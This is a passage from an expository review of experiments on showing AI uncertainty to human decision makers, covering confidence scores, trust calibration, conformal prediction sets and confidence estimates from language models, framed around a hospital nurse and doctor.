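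Early results were mixed. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust, which means trusting a prediction more when it is more likely to be right. But performance did not improve significantly, according to a summary by Holstein and colleagues. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) describes two other studies. Lim and Dey (2011) found that showing high uncertainty could significantly lower users' trust, while Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that a confidence percentage had little effect on reliance when people also knew the model's overall accuracy.

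### A small gain in accuracy

Marusich and colleagues did find an improvement in accuracy. They ran two preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and methods recorded in advance. In the first, 445 online participants each read 40 descriptions of people and chose between two answers, such as whether a student would pass or fail a class. One group worked alone, a second saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the AI's accuracy was 76% to 88%, depending on the dataset. All participants learned after each answer whether it was correct.

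The third group was the most accurate, but most of the gain came from the prediction itself. The paper's test statistics imply that the prediction raised accuracy by about 1.15 standard deviations and the uncertainty display added another 0.27 (p = 0.049). If people's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the display would have added about two correct answers in 100. The third group's confidence in their own answers also matched their accuracy most closely, and they did not take significantly longer to decide.

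The second experiment compared four displays among 600 people. Each display showed either a single probability or a range, drawn as a needle on a dial or as a dotplot. Accuracy did not differ significantly between single values and ranges (p = 0.60) or between needles and dotplots (p = 0.69). The paper concludes that the benefit of showing uncertainty generalises across displays. However, all the participants saw some form of uncertainty, so the experiment could not test whether each display was better than a prediction alone.

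Accuracy may have improved here and not in 2020 because the uncertainty estimates were better. Marusich and colleagues suspect that many earlier studies used poor estimates. Some researchers invented the confidence values, and others displayed a model's raw probabilities without reporting how well calibrated they were. Marusich and colleagues checked theirs against the known outcomes. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, because no group in either experiment saw poor estimates.

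Chance is another possible explanation. If the true benefit is 0.27 standard deviations, an experiment with 50 people in each group would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Finding one four times out of five would take about 210 people in each group. A small study with no significant improvement is therefore compatible with a benefit of this size. The true benefit could also be smaller, since results that only just reach significance tend to be overestimates.

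### Confident and doubtful predictions

An ideal display would lead people to follow confident predictions more often and doubtful ones less often, so the overall rate of following might hardly change. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore examined the two kinds of prediction separately in *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance*.

Their participants played admissions officers and predicted how applicants to a graduate school would rank, from 0 to 100. They could adopt a model's prediction or enter their own, and earned a bonus of up to $1 for accuracy. Some predictions came alone. Others came with a violin plot of the possible values, or with a row of question marks in which more golden marks meant more uncertainty. The researchers ran the experiment with 50 people and repeated it with 27 others and new applicants. The table shows how often participants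 adopted the model's prediction:

| Prediction | Participants | Prediction alone | With violin plot | With question marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty | First group (50) | 59% | 65% | 74% |
| Low uncertainty | Second group (27) | 56% | 69% | 70% |
| High uncertainty | First group (50) | 58% | 53% | 52% |
| High uncertainty | Second group (27) | 38% | 44% | 30% |

When uncertainty was low, the two displays together raised the odds of adopting the prediction by a factor of 1.56 in the first group (95% interval 1.11 to 2.20) and 1.85 in the second (1.17 to 2.92). When uncertainty was high, they had no significant effect on reliance. (The paper's text gives an adoption rate of only 35% to 40% without a display, but its own chart shows 56% to 59%. The lower figures seem to come from treating an odds ratio as if it were the odds.)

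The extra reliance did not significantly reduce participants' errors. For predictions with low uncertainty, the average error fell by about 1.5 points in both groups (p = 0.14 and 0.23), which is roughly what one should expect from such a change in behaviour. If a participant's own predictions are typically 10 points worse than the model's, adopting the model's prediction in one more case out of ten reduces the average error by only 1 point. The experiment was probably too small to detect an effect of this size, so it is only weak evidence that the displays had no benefit.

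An uncertain prediction can still be better than a person's own guess, particularly when unusual applicants are hard for both the person and the model to judge. In Zhao and colleagues' study, even when the model's uncertainty was high, participants' average error was 4 to 5 points lower when they could see its predictions than when they saw only the applicants' data. This gives reason to doubt the researchers' assumption that people should reject the model's prediction in such cases.

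### Trust ratings and behaviour

The violin plot did best in the trust questionnaire. Compared with the prediction alone, it at least doubled the odds of a higher rating on several items, and participants also rated it above the question marks for reliability. But the question marks appeared to be better at matching participants' reliance to the model's uncertainty, although each significant difference between the two displays occurred in only one of the two groups. A hospital that chose between these displays by questionnaire would probably pick the violin plot and might see less change in behaviour than with the question marks.

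*Trusting AI* (Reyes and colleagues, 2025) measured people's trust and whether they changed their decisions, using scenes from three simple games. For example, participants saw which way an AI expected a ghost in *Pac-Man* to go and chose their next move. They then saw the same scene again with up to four arrows, whose thickness showed how likely each path was. The analysis covered 147 people and nine scenes.

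Trust rose for 48% of participants and fell for 52% when uncertainty was shown. Among the 43 people with a negative attitude towards AI, it rose for 58%. That group's average rise was 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.05 for the other 104 participants. The difference was significant and of medium size (d = 0.51), but it does not prove that uncertainty displays make sceptics more trusting, because the version without uncertainty always came first and trust that starts low has more room to rise. A control group that saw each scene twice without uncertainty would have shown how much trust changes anyway. A regression in the same paper links greater trust to more positive attitudes, which is hard to reconcile with the main finding.

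A third of participants changed their move in more than half of the scenes. Participants did this much more often when the display used colour saturation (56%) than when it used size (24%) or transparency (11%). But each cue appeared in only one game (saturation in penalty kicks, size in *Pac-Man* and transparency in *Minesweeper*), so participants may have found it easier to change their minds about a penalty kick. The researchers also did not assess whether the new moves were better, so the experiment provides no evidence about decision quality.

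*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) criticises the common practice of measuring trust with a general rating that is not linked to how well the model performs. The 0.39-point rise in the game study, for example, could be good or bad, depending on whether participants had trusted the system too little or too much beforehand.

### Labels for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

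The nurse's screen could also show why a prediction is uncertain. Holstein and colleagues tested such explanations with house prices in two experiments, each with 80 people. Participants first estimated a price, then saw a range from a simulated AI and could revise their estimate. The researchers measured reliance as the share of the gap between a person's first estimate and the middle of the range that the person closed when revising. Someone who starts at $300,000, sees a range centred on $400,000 and moves to $350,000 scores 0.5.

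In the first experiment, half the participants learned that the ranges reflected "data uncertainty" (aleatoric) and the other half that they reflected "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). Both groups relied less on wider ranges. Reliance fell more steeply with the knowledge label (slope of −0.51) than with the data label (−0.34), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). The paper's conclusion nevertheless presents this difference as a finding.

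The second experiment compared a single range with a range that came with a rating, from "very low" to "very high", for each of two sources of uncertainty. Average reliance was almost the same, at 0.48 and 0.45 (p = 0.32). Among people who saw both sources, reliance averaged 0.88 when both ratings were very low and 0.18 when both were very high. Which source the uncertainty came from again made no significant difference. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw the two sources rejected highly uncertain advice outright more often than people who saw a single range, although the difference was not quite significant for epistemic uncertainty.

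In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) studied the same question with 240 people who predicted health insurance costs. Showing either kind of uncertainty reduced reliance compared with showing none. Aleatoric uncertainty reduced it more than epistemic uncertainty, the reverse of the trend in the first house-price experiment. Participants still found the system slightly more useful and satisfying when it showed uncertainty.

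It is therefore unclear what effect the labels have, or what effect they should have. Someone who can only revise a price has little reason to treat two equally wide ranges differently, but a nurse who can also order a test or ask a specialist does. An experiment that let participants seek more information would be a fairer test of whether the distinction is useful.

Neither house-price experiment measured whether the revised estimates were more accurate. In the first, the researchers moved the middle of each simulated range away from the true price by three quarters of the stated uncertainty. For a house worth $400,000, the middle was wrong by $30,000 at 10% uncertainty and by $180,000 at 60%. It was reasonable to rely less on the wider ranges there only because the stated uncertainty reflected the size of the error.

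### Numbers or traffic lights

Markus and colleagues compared two displays in an office task. The 104 participants, about half of them students, answered ten customer emails about Wi-Fi adapters by choosing from eight prepared replies. An AI ranked the replies, and participants knew that its first choice was right 80% of the time. One group saw a decimal score beside each reply, and the other saw a red, yellow or green light.

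Overall accuracy was nearly identical, at 92% with numbers and 91% with lights. The groups differed significantly on three emails:

| Email | AI's first and second choices | Correct with numbers | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | Details not reported | 96% | 80% |
| Sixth | 0.50 (yellow), 0.24 (red) | 96% | 84% |
| Ninth | 0.57 (yellow), 0.43 (yellow) | 66% | 88% |

The paper is inconsistent about which two emails the AI got wrong, but its discussion fits the sixth and ninth. Both times, the right reply was the AI's second choice. In the sixth email, this reply had a red light, which may have discouraged people from choosing it. In the ninth, both replies had yellow lights, so participants who saw lights had to read the replies and choose, while those who saw numbers could pick the reply with the higher score, which was wrong. Whether the lights helped depended on where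 the boundary between red and yellow happened to fall.

This explanation came after the results, and the statistical evidence for it is weak. With nine comparisons (everyone got the tenth email right), a strict correction requires a p-value below about 0.006, and the smallest was 0.007. Participants rated their workload at 32 out of 100 with lights and 27 with numbers, but the difference was not significant. The experiment had no group without uncertainty information, so it cannot show whether either display was better than the ranking alone.

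### When people do not know what to do next

A nurse may understand that the system is unsure and still not know how to respond. "The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?" (Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that compared recommendations alone with recommendations that included uncertainty. Showing uncertainty did not improve the joint performance of person and system, or the person's understanding of the system.

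They also tested the uncertainty display together with guidance about what people and the system are each good at. With this guidance, participants were significantly better at keeping their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Joint performance also improved somewhat.

On the ward, such guidance could help the nurse decide when to use her own observations. In the earlier example, a patient's appearance was informative only in the 30% group. She could not learn this from the score alone, but the screen could also show the instruction "For scores near 30%, examine the patient before deciding." The hospital would first have to confirm the rule from its own records.

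### What confidence can add to a two-choice question

Many of these experiments measure accuracy on questions where both kinds of mistake count equally. A confidence figure then adds little, as in Hullman's example of the two buses, because an answer with a well-calibrated confidence of 60% is still the better choice for someone with no other information.

Suppose a well-calibrated system answers 100 such questions, 60 of them with 95% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. A person working alone gets 70% of the first 60 right. The table shows the expected number of correct answers for two levels of skill on the other 40:

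| How the person uses the AI | Person is 55% accurate on the doubtful 40 | Person is 75% accurate on the doubtful 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 64 | 72 |
| Follows it on a random half of all questions | 72.5 | 76.5 |
| Follows it on all 60 confident answers and half the doubtful ones | 80 | 84 |
| Follows it only on the 60 confident answers | 79 | 87 |
| Always follows it | 81 | 81 |

The less skilled person should always follow the AI, so an ideal decision maker with her skills would gain nothing from the confidence figures. But a real person who follows only half of the advice improves from 72.5 to 80 if the figures lead her to accept all the confident answers. Zhao and colleagues observed this kind of change in reliance, and it may explain the small gain that Marusich and colleagues found.

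The more skilled person can beat the system, but only by using knowledge or ability that it lacks. In the experiments by Marusich and colleagues, people and AI had the same information. In the first experiment, seven of the 148 people who saw uncertainty were more accurate than the AI, compared with two of the 150 who saw only its prediction. With only nine such people, the difference could easily be due to chance. No experiment described here is reported to have given extra information to only some participants, which would test this explanation directly.

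The nurse stands to gain more from a display because one of her two possible mistakes is worse than the other. A score can therefore change her decision even if she has no information beyond what the system uses. This may be one reason the bus experiment, in which waiting and missing the bus also had unequal consequences, found a clearer benefit. Experiments that measure only accuracy could therefore underestimate how useful a display is on the ward.

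### Other explanations for the mixed results

Random confidence figures cannot help anyone, so the quality of the estimate must matter in extreme cases. It is less clear whether better calibration improves decisions in practice. According to Markus and colleagues, Cao and colleagues found in 2024 that calibrated scores did not consistently outperform ordinary probability scores. This counts against the idea that poor calibration explains most of the disappointing results. But calibration is only part of quality. A system that gives 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its figures do not help anyone decide which answers to check.

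In an exploratory analysis by Schäfer and colleagues, neither numeracy nor familiarity with the format appeared to influence joint performance. The difficulty and type of case seemed to matter more. Numeracy may still play a role, since many people find probabilities hard to interpret and the researchers did not test whether teaching people to read them made a difference.

Researchers also tend to exclude the people who would struggle most. Of the 162 people who started the quiz for the admissions experiment, 56 (about a third) failed it and could not take part. Two of its five questions tested whether they could read the uncertainty displays. Holstein and colleagues excluded anyone who twice failed a test about uncertainty. Such screening makes sense for studying how people use information they have understood, but a hospital cannot exclude nurses who misread a display. In the nurse-scheduling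 study, even experienced staff misread the shaded bands.

People's confidence in their own judgement probably affects how they use the display. Holstein and colleagues cite a study by Cau and colleagues in which people's own uncertainty influenced how far they relied on uncertain AI advice. Participants' explanations of their choices in the admissions experiment give some idea of how this works. When they adopted the model's prediction, half of their explanations were that they agreed with it or found it reasonable. When they rejected it, 63% were that it was not good or realistic enough. Only about one explanation in eight gave the model's uncertainty as the reason. Participants seem to have mostly compared the prediction with their own impression and paid less attention to the display.

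The displays can also change self-confidence. Zhao and colleagues found that both displays at least tripled the odds of a higher confidence rating, although errors did not fall significantly. In the game study, confidence fell for 56% of participants and rose for 44%. Neither result is good or bad in itself, so it is more informative to test whether people are most confident when they are right, as Marusich and colleagues did. Holstein and colleagues left self-confidence out because their participants already had a lot to take in, so their results cannot show whether it explains the differences between people.

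### Committing to an answer first

Asking people for their own answer before they see the advice lets researchers measure reliance, but it may also change how much people rely on the advice. For example, if a participant values a house at $300,000, an AI range of $360,000 to $440,000 implies that she is probably wrong. A range of $160,000 to $640,000 has the same midpoint but includes her estimate, so she may take it as confirmation, even though the AI is much less certain.

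The house-price experiments fit this description. When people's first estimate was inside the range, they moved less towards its middle. For the least uncertain advice, the reliance measure was 0.57 lower in the first experiment and 0.38 lower in the second. Keeping an estimate that falls inside the range is often sensible. But a very wide range includes almost everyone's estimate, and people who feel confirmed may stop looking for more information.

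A probability may carry less of this risk because it does not contain or exclude the person's answer in the same way. Holstein and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which probability scores helped reduce the influence of prior beliefs. But all participants in the house-price experiments gave a first estimate, so these experiments cannot show what would have happened without one.

The closest test that Markus and colleagues describe is a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which used designs that slow people down and make them think about each recommendation. Participants relied less on wrong advice but found the process more demanding and less pleasant. A nurse could probably accept one extra question about a patient whose score is uncertain. But if she had to enter her own estimate for all 100 patients before seeing any scores, she might start entering numbers without thinking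 about them.

### Effects over time

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. The typical participant finished in 14 minutes in the first house-price experiment and 26 in the second, and the email task took about 40 minutes. People's first reactions to a display may fade as they get used to it, or they may need weeks to learn how to use it.

Zhao and colleagues checked for changes within a session. Of their 77 participants, 70 showed no clear trend over the 18 decisions in which they saw a prediction, six adopted the model's prediction every time, and only one changed noticeably. But they were not told the right answer after each decision, so they had little reason to change. Participants in Marusich and colleagues' experiments did get this feedback, which may have helped them learn what the display meant.

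Nurses learn under worse conditions than either group. Suppose a nurse follows 20 patients with a risk score of 30%. She should expect six to deteriorate if the score is right, and three if the real risk is 15%. Either risk could easily produce four or five, so after 20 patients she may still not know whether to believe the display. She will learn even more slowly if her calls prevent some patients from deteriorating.

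## Prediction sets as a display of several possible answers

When a question has many possible answers, a display can show a prediction set, which is a list of the plausible answers, instead of a single answer with a confidence figure. The most popular way to build a prediction set is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). It works with any existing model, even if the model's probabilities are not calibrated.

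### From 99 past cases to a list

Suppose the ward has a second system, which gives the doctor probabilities for five causes of sudden breathlessness. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common "split" version of the method, which uses cases held back from training. For a target of 90%, the developers could proceed as follows:

1. They take 99 past patients whose cause of breathlessness is now known.
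2. They give each patient a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true cause. If the model gave it 70%, the score is 0.30. High scores mean that the truth fitted the model badly.
3. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Say it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, the software lists every cause that would score 0.85 or less, which means every cause with a probability of at least 15%.

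| Cause | Patient E | Patient F | Patient G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 88% | 80% | 42% |
| Blood clot in the lung | 5% | 16% | 40% |
| Heart failure | 4% | 2% | 10% |
| Asthma | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| Anaemia | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| **Prediction set** | Pneumonia | Pneumonia, clot | Pneumonia, clot |

The cut-off is the 90th score because the new patient counts too. If she is like the other 99, her score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The true cause passes the cut-off when that rank is 90 or lower, which happens 90% of the time. In general, developers find the cut-off's rank by adding one to the number of examples, multiplying by the target and rounding up. With only eight examples and a 90% target, the cut-off would be the ninth smallest score, which does not exist, so the software has to list every cause.

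This argument holds even if the model is poor. A model that guessed at random would also reach 90%, but its lists would contain nearly every possible answer.

### What the 90% refers to

The guarantee, known as coverage, is an average over patients. Suppose the true cause is in the set for 95% of 900 ordinary patients and 45% of 100 kidney patients. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, although the set omits the true cause for most kidney patients. Developers can calculate a separate cut-off for each group they name in advance, but each group needs its own examples. Coverage for every individual patient is impossible without assumptions about the data. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers nevertheless describe the method as giving "personalized" uncertainty.

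The 90% is also an average over possible choices of the 99 examples. A hospital normally chooses them once, so its own long-run coverage may be above or below 90%. The standard deviation across possible choices is about 3 percentage points with 99 examples and 1.5 with 399.

Finally, the new patient and the held-out ones must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this condition. Some newer methods reweight the examples when developers know how the cases have changed. Others adjust the cut-off after recent misses, but they need prompt data on outcomes, which a hospital may not have.

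### What the length of a set shows

A longer list shows greater uncertainty, and readers can see this without knowing statistics. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) built sets for 25,000 ordinary photographs with 1,000 possible labels. About 56% of the sets had at most one label, while 17% had more than 15.

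The list does not show how probable each cause is. Patients F and G have the same set, but a clot is much more likely for G. If a scan counts as a loss of 1 unit and a missed clot as 5, and the probabilities are sound, the doctor should scan G and not F. Listing the causes in order of probability would not distinguish these patients either, because the order is the same for both.

A list with only one entry can also look like certainty. Patient E's list contains only pneumonia, although the model gives other causes a combined probability of 12%.

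### Adaptive sets against fixed lists

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) used a preregistered experiment to test whether the varying length of conformal sets helps people. They assigned 450 online participants to one of three tasks: recognising objects photographed from odd angles and shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a Wikipedia sentence. In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list and showed no probabilities. Participants learned the right answer after each response.

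The effects on accuracy below are in standard deviations (Cohen's d):

| Task | Average set size | Sets compared with no help | Sets compared with top three | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 83% |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Names | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91% |

All six differences were significant. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three answers. The sets did not consistently make people faster. On the emotion and name tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people using its sets.

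Prediction sets had the largest advantage over the other displays when they contained a single answer. Such a set shows the model's top answer and implies high confidence in it. The sets may therefore have helped mainly by showing people when to accept the top answer, which a confidence percentage could also do. No group in the experiment saw the top answer with one, so the two displays were not compared.

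Participants picked an answer from the conformal set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the varying size of the sets helps people see when to trust them. But the similar averages do not show that people chose an answer outside the set when the set was wrong. Someone who rejected a random 8% of sets with 92% coverage would match the coverage exactly, but nearly all the sets they rejected would contain the correct answer.

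The screen for the emotion task stated, "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the list. This wording encourages participants to apply an average to a single case. The average can also hide poor performance on some kinds of case. People with prediction sets tended to do worse than people without help on kinds of object that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries.

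### Familiar and unfamiliar images

Zhang and colleagues compared prediction sets with a single answer. Their 600 participants each labelled 16 photographs, four of them ordinary and 12 altered with heavy blur, snow or frost effects, and earned 25 cents for each correct label. Participants either had no AI help or saw one of three displays: the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set listed in order of probability. All could search the full list of 1,000 labels. The researchers called an image hard if the model gave the right label a low probability.

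| Images | Average set size | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Altered, easy | 5 or 28 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Altered, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Altered, hard, larger sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

(The intervals in the first row overlap. Easy altered images came in two groups, with average set sizes of 5 and 28.)

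Sets helped most on hard altered images and did worst on easy ones, where a short answer with a probability was enough. On the hard altered images with the largest sets, people without AI help were right 52.2% of the time, and people shown a list of about 91 labels did only about as well. The shorter displays lowered accuracy on these images because the right label was in the top ten for only 20% of them.

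Averaged over all the images, accuracy was 66% with prediction sets, 64% with the top ten answers, 63% with the top answer and 41% without help. The small lead for prediction sets depends on the mix of images, three quarters of which were altered. A workplace with mostly easy, familiar cases might do better with the top answer.

The result for altered images also needs care, because the coverage guarantee does not apply to them. The sets still contained the right label for 90% of the hard altered images in the experiment, because the method produced much longer sets for these images. Coverage was around 80% for other selections of altered images. The experiment therefore tested unfamiliar cases where long sets showed that the model was uncertain, but not cases like kidney patient B, where a model is confidently wrong and the set would be short and misleading.

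Even when a prediction set includes the right answer, the person still has to pick it out. When people using prediction sets mislabelled an ordinary image, the set contained the right label 60% of the time.

### Choosing only from the set

A designer can go further and prevent people from choosing anything outside the set. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed this design so that people would not have to judge when to trust the system, and tested it with simulated experts. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) then tested it with 2,751 people, who made 194,407 choices about noisy photographs in 16 categories. In the strict version, people had to choose from the set, while in the lenient version they could click "Other" and choose any category. On their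 own, people were right 76.0% of the time and the model 84.8%.

People were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive level of coverage. With the lenient version, they sometimes answered correctly when the set lacked the right answer, but they more often answered wrongly when the set contained it. The count of these wrong answers, unlike the difference in accuracy, slightly overstates the benefit of restricting people to the set, because it includes wrong choices from within the set, which the strict version also permits.

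The researchers also used data to choose the level of coverage. With higher coverage, lists omit the right answer less often but are longer, and people generally did better with shorter lists as long as the right answer was included. The search algorithm assumes that someone who correctly picks "dog" from "dog, cat, bear" would also have picked it from "dog, cat". One response therefore provides information about many levels of coverage, so the algorithm needs fewer trials.

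*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) restates the argument for restricting people to the prediction set, which is that good results under free choice depend on people learning when to pick an answer outside it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compare the design to aircraft systems that block certain actions by the pilot. But under this restriction, a person who knows the right answer cannot give it if the set omits it. The same research group examined this problem in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024).

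A little algebra shows when each side is right. Let c be the coverage. When the right answer is in the set, suppose people with free choice wrongly go outside it with probability w, and would have picked correctly with probability a if the system had stopped them. When the right answer is missing, suppose they find it with probability r. Restriction improves accuracy if

c × w × a > (1 − c) × r

If w = 5%, a = 80% and r = 30%, restriction at 90% coverage prevents 3.6 errors per 100 cases and causes 3, a net gain of 0.6. For the kidney patients, whose coverage is 45%, it prevents 1.8 and causes 16.5. The hospital's overall figures could therefore look fine even if restriction harmed the patients who most needed someone to overrule the system.

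The experiment is strong evidence for restriction in its own setting, where the participants were not specialists and had only the picture. A doctor at the bedside has a higher r, and one missed clot may matter more than several needless scans. A sensible compromise for the ward would be to let the doctor choose an answer outside the set but ask for a reason. This would also give the developers a record of what the sets omit.

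### Whether coverage is what a decision maker needs

Hullman and colleagues question the guarantee itself. Unlike calibrated probabilities, a prediction set does not show which of its members are more likely. They find no single best way to use a set for someone who wants the lowest average loss.

They formalise several ways in which people might read a set. Suppose a doctor initially thinks the chances of pneumonia, heart failure and a clot are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The system then gives a set with 90% coverage that contains only heart failure and a clot. One reader divides the 90% in proportion to the initial chances, which gives a clot 30%. Another treats the two listed causes as the only possibilities and equally likely, which gives a clot 50%. If a scan carries a loss of 2 units and a missed clot a loss of 5, scanning is worthwhile when the chance of a clot is above 40%. Only the second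 reader would therefore scan, and neither can tell from the set which estimate is right.

The choice of coverage can also matter more than the guarantee. Consider the ward's original question of whether a patient will deteriorate, with its 100 patients as the held-out examples:

| Display | 5% risk | 30% risk | 70% risk | Lowest loss if a call costs 1 | Lowest loss if a call costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
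| Sets, 90% target | Stable | Either | Either | 55 | 95 |
| Sets, 80% target | Stable | Stable | Deteriorates | 70 | 80 |
| Full scores | 5% | 30% | 70% | 55 | 80 |

With an 80% target, the prediction sets lead to the same mistake about the middle group as the plain screen. With a 90% target, they correct it but merge the middle group with the high-risk group, which is a problem when the doctor is busy. The scores suit both situations, but neither target does, even though both kinds of set achieve their stated coverage.

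Defenders of prediction sets can reply with a theoretical result by Kiyani and colleagues (2025), which Hullman and colleagues report. It applies to cautious decision makers, who want a limit on their loss that holds with, say, 90% probability. If they know only the set and its coverage, their best rule is to find each action's worst outcome across the answers in the set, then choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Hullman and colleagues accept that this rule may suit some medical decisions.

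The rule ignores the remaining 10%. Patient E's set contains only pneumonia, so the rule gives no reason to scan for a clot. But if E's set has a 10% chance of missing the true diagnosis, that entire 10% could be a clot. With a loss of 20 units for a missed clot, the expected loss from not scanning could then be 2 units, compared with 1 for scanning. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) addresses this kind of objective, seeking the rule and accompanying sets that give the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution compatible with the coverage. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) considers outcomes that depend on the action, such as recovery with or without a drug. It uses a separate set for each action and examines which guarantee would justify choosing by the worst case. These papers define the use of sets more precisely, but their theorems do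 not show whether people follow the best rule.

There are also practical arguments for prediction sets. Calibrating probabilities for many answers takes far more data than finding the single cut-off that a set needs. People also use probabilities imperfectly, and a short list can save them from considering 1,000 labels or remind them of a cause they had forgotten. Hullman and her co-authors cite interviews by Lu and colleagues in which clinicians described using sets to rule dangerous conditions in or out. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) acknowledges the experiments that favour sets but still describes a gap between progress in the methods and their practical impact.

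The clinicians' use needs the most care, because a dangerous condition can be worth checking for even when it is too unlikely to be in the set. With the cut-off of 15%, the set leaves out a clot with a probability of 14%, although a scan is worthwhile above 5% if missing a clot is 20 times as bad as doing a scan. The ward could calibrate the probability of a clot separately and show it whenever it exceeds the threshold for a scan, even if a clot is not in the set. This calibration is a yes-or-no problem and needs much less data.

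## Showing uncertainty in the output of language models and agents

A prediction set needs a fixed list of possible answers, but nobody can list everything a language model might write. Suppose the nurse asks an assistant built on a language model to summarise a patient's record before an operation. It writes: "She takes warfarin, has no known allergies and last ate at 8 a.m." If these three claims have a 95%, 90% and 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the whole sentence has about a 51% chance of being right. A single score of 51% would make the nurse doubt all three claims, although the meal time most needs checking.

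Language models calculate probabilities for words, not for claims. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. After "the patient last ate at", the token "8" might get 55%, "eight" 35% and "10" 10%. The two ways of writing eight o'clock have 90% between them, so the probability of either token alone understates the model's confidence in the time. Even the 90% is not the chance that the patient ate at eight, because if a colleague entered the wrong time in the record, the model can give that time a probability near 100%.

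### Three ways to estimate confidence

Developers can score an answer using the probabilities the model assigns to its words. Multiplying these probabilities penalises long answers, since a 20-word sentence scores only 12% even if each word has a probability of 90%. Many methods therefore use an average that corrects for length, which gives 90% in this example. In another method, P(True), developers show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability the model assigns to the word "true" as the score.

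The software can also run the model several times on the same question, with some randomness in the generation, and measure how often the answers agree. If seven of ten runs give 8 a.m. and three give 10 a.m., the confidence in 8 a.m. is 70%. The software has to group answers by meaning, so that "eight in the morning" counts as 8 a.m. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), each sample is a complete run of the model, including its reasoning, so ten samples need roughly ten times the computation of one. Like the members of an ensemble, the runs can share a mistake, such as a wrong time in the record.

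The simplest method is to ask the assistant to state its confidence as a number, such as "8 a.m., 90% confident". This takes one run and works with commercial models whose word probabilities are not available. But the number is generated text, like the answer itself, and the wording of the prompt can affect it. Some researchers also run the model several times and average the stated confidence across the runs that gave the most common answer. If seven of ten runs answer 8 a.m. with an average stated confidence of 90%, the combined figure is 90%, which does not account for the three runs that disagreed.

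Researchers have not settled which uncertainty estimate is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes conflicting results from earlier comparisons and shows that, even for the same answers, which method looks better can depend on how researchers evaluate them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that after training on human feedback, a model's stated confidence can be better calibrated than its word probabilities, but that prompting alone does not consistently remove overconfidence.

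### How well calibrated recent models are

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models for an answer and a probability on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some needed calculation or spatial reasoning, and others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Someone who guesses among the four options and always states 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

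The benchmark ranks models by Brier score, which depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated model scores 0.16 if its confidence is always 80%.

Newer models can still be badly overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question-answering agents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. In the version with buried evidence, it gave 22 wrong answers with at least 90% confidence and only four with 60% to 89%. A user who checked only the answers in the lower range would have missed those 22 errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the clean version and mildly overconfident in the buried one.

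Extra training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate, but the error remains larger on unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a training method with the combined estimate described above. Expected calibration error fell from 17.6 to 9.7 points on questions like those in the training data, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on other questions. The error on unfamiliar questions after training was about the same as the error on familiar questions before it.

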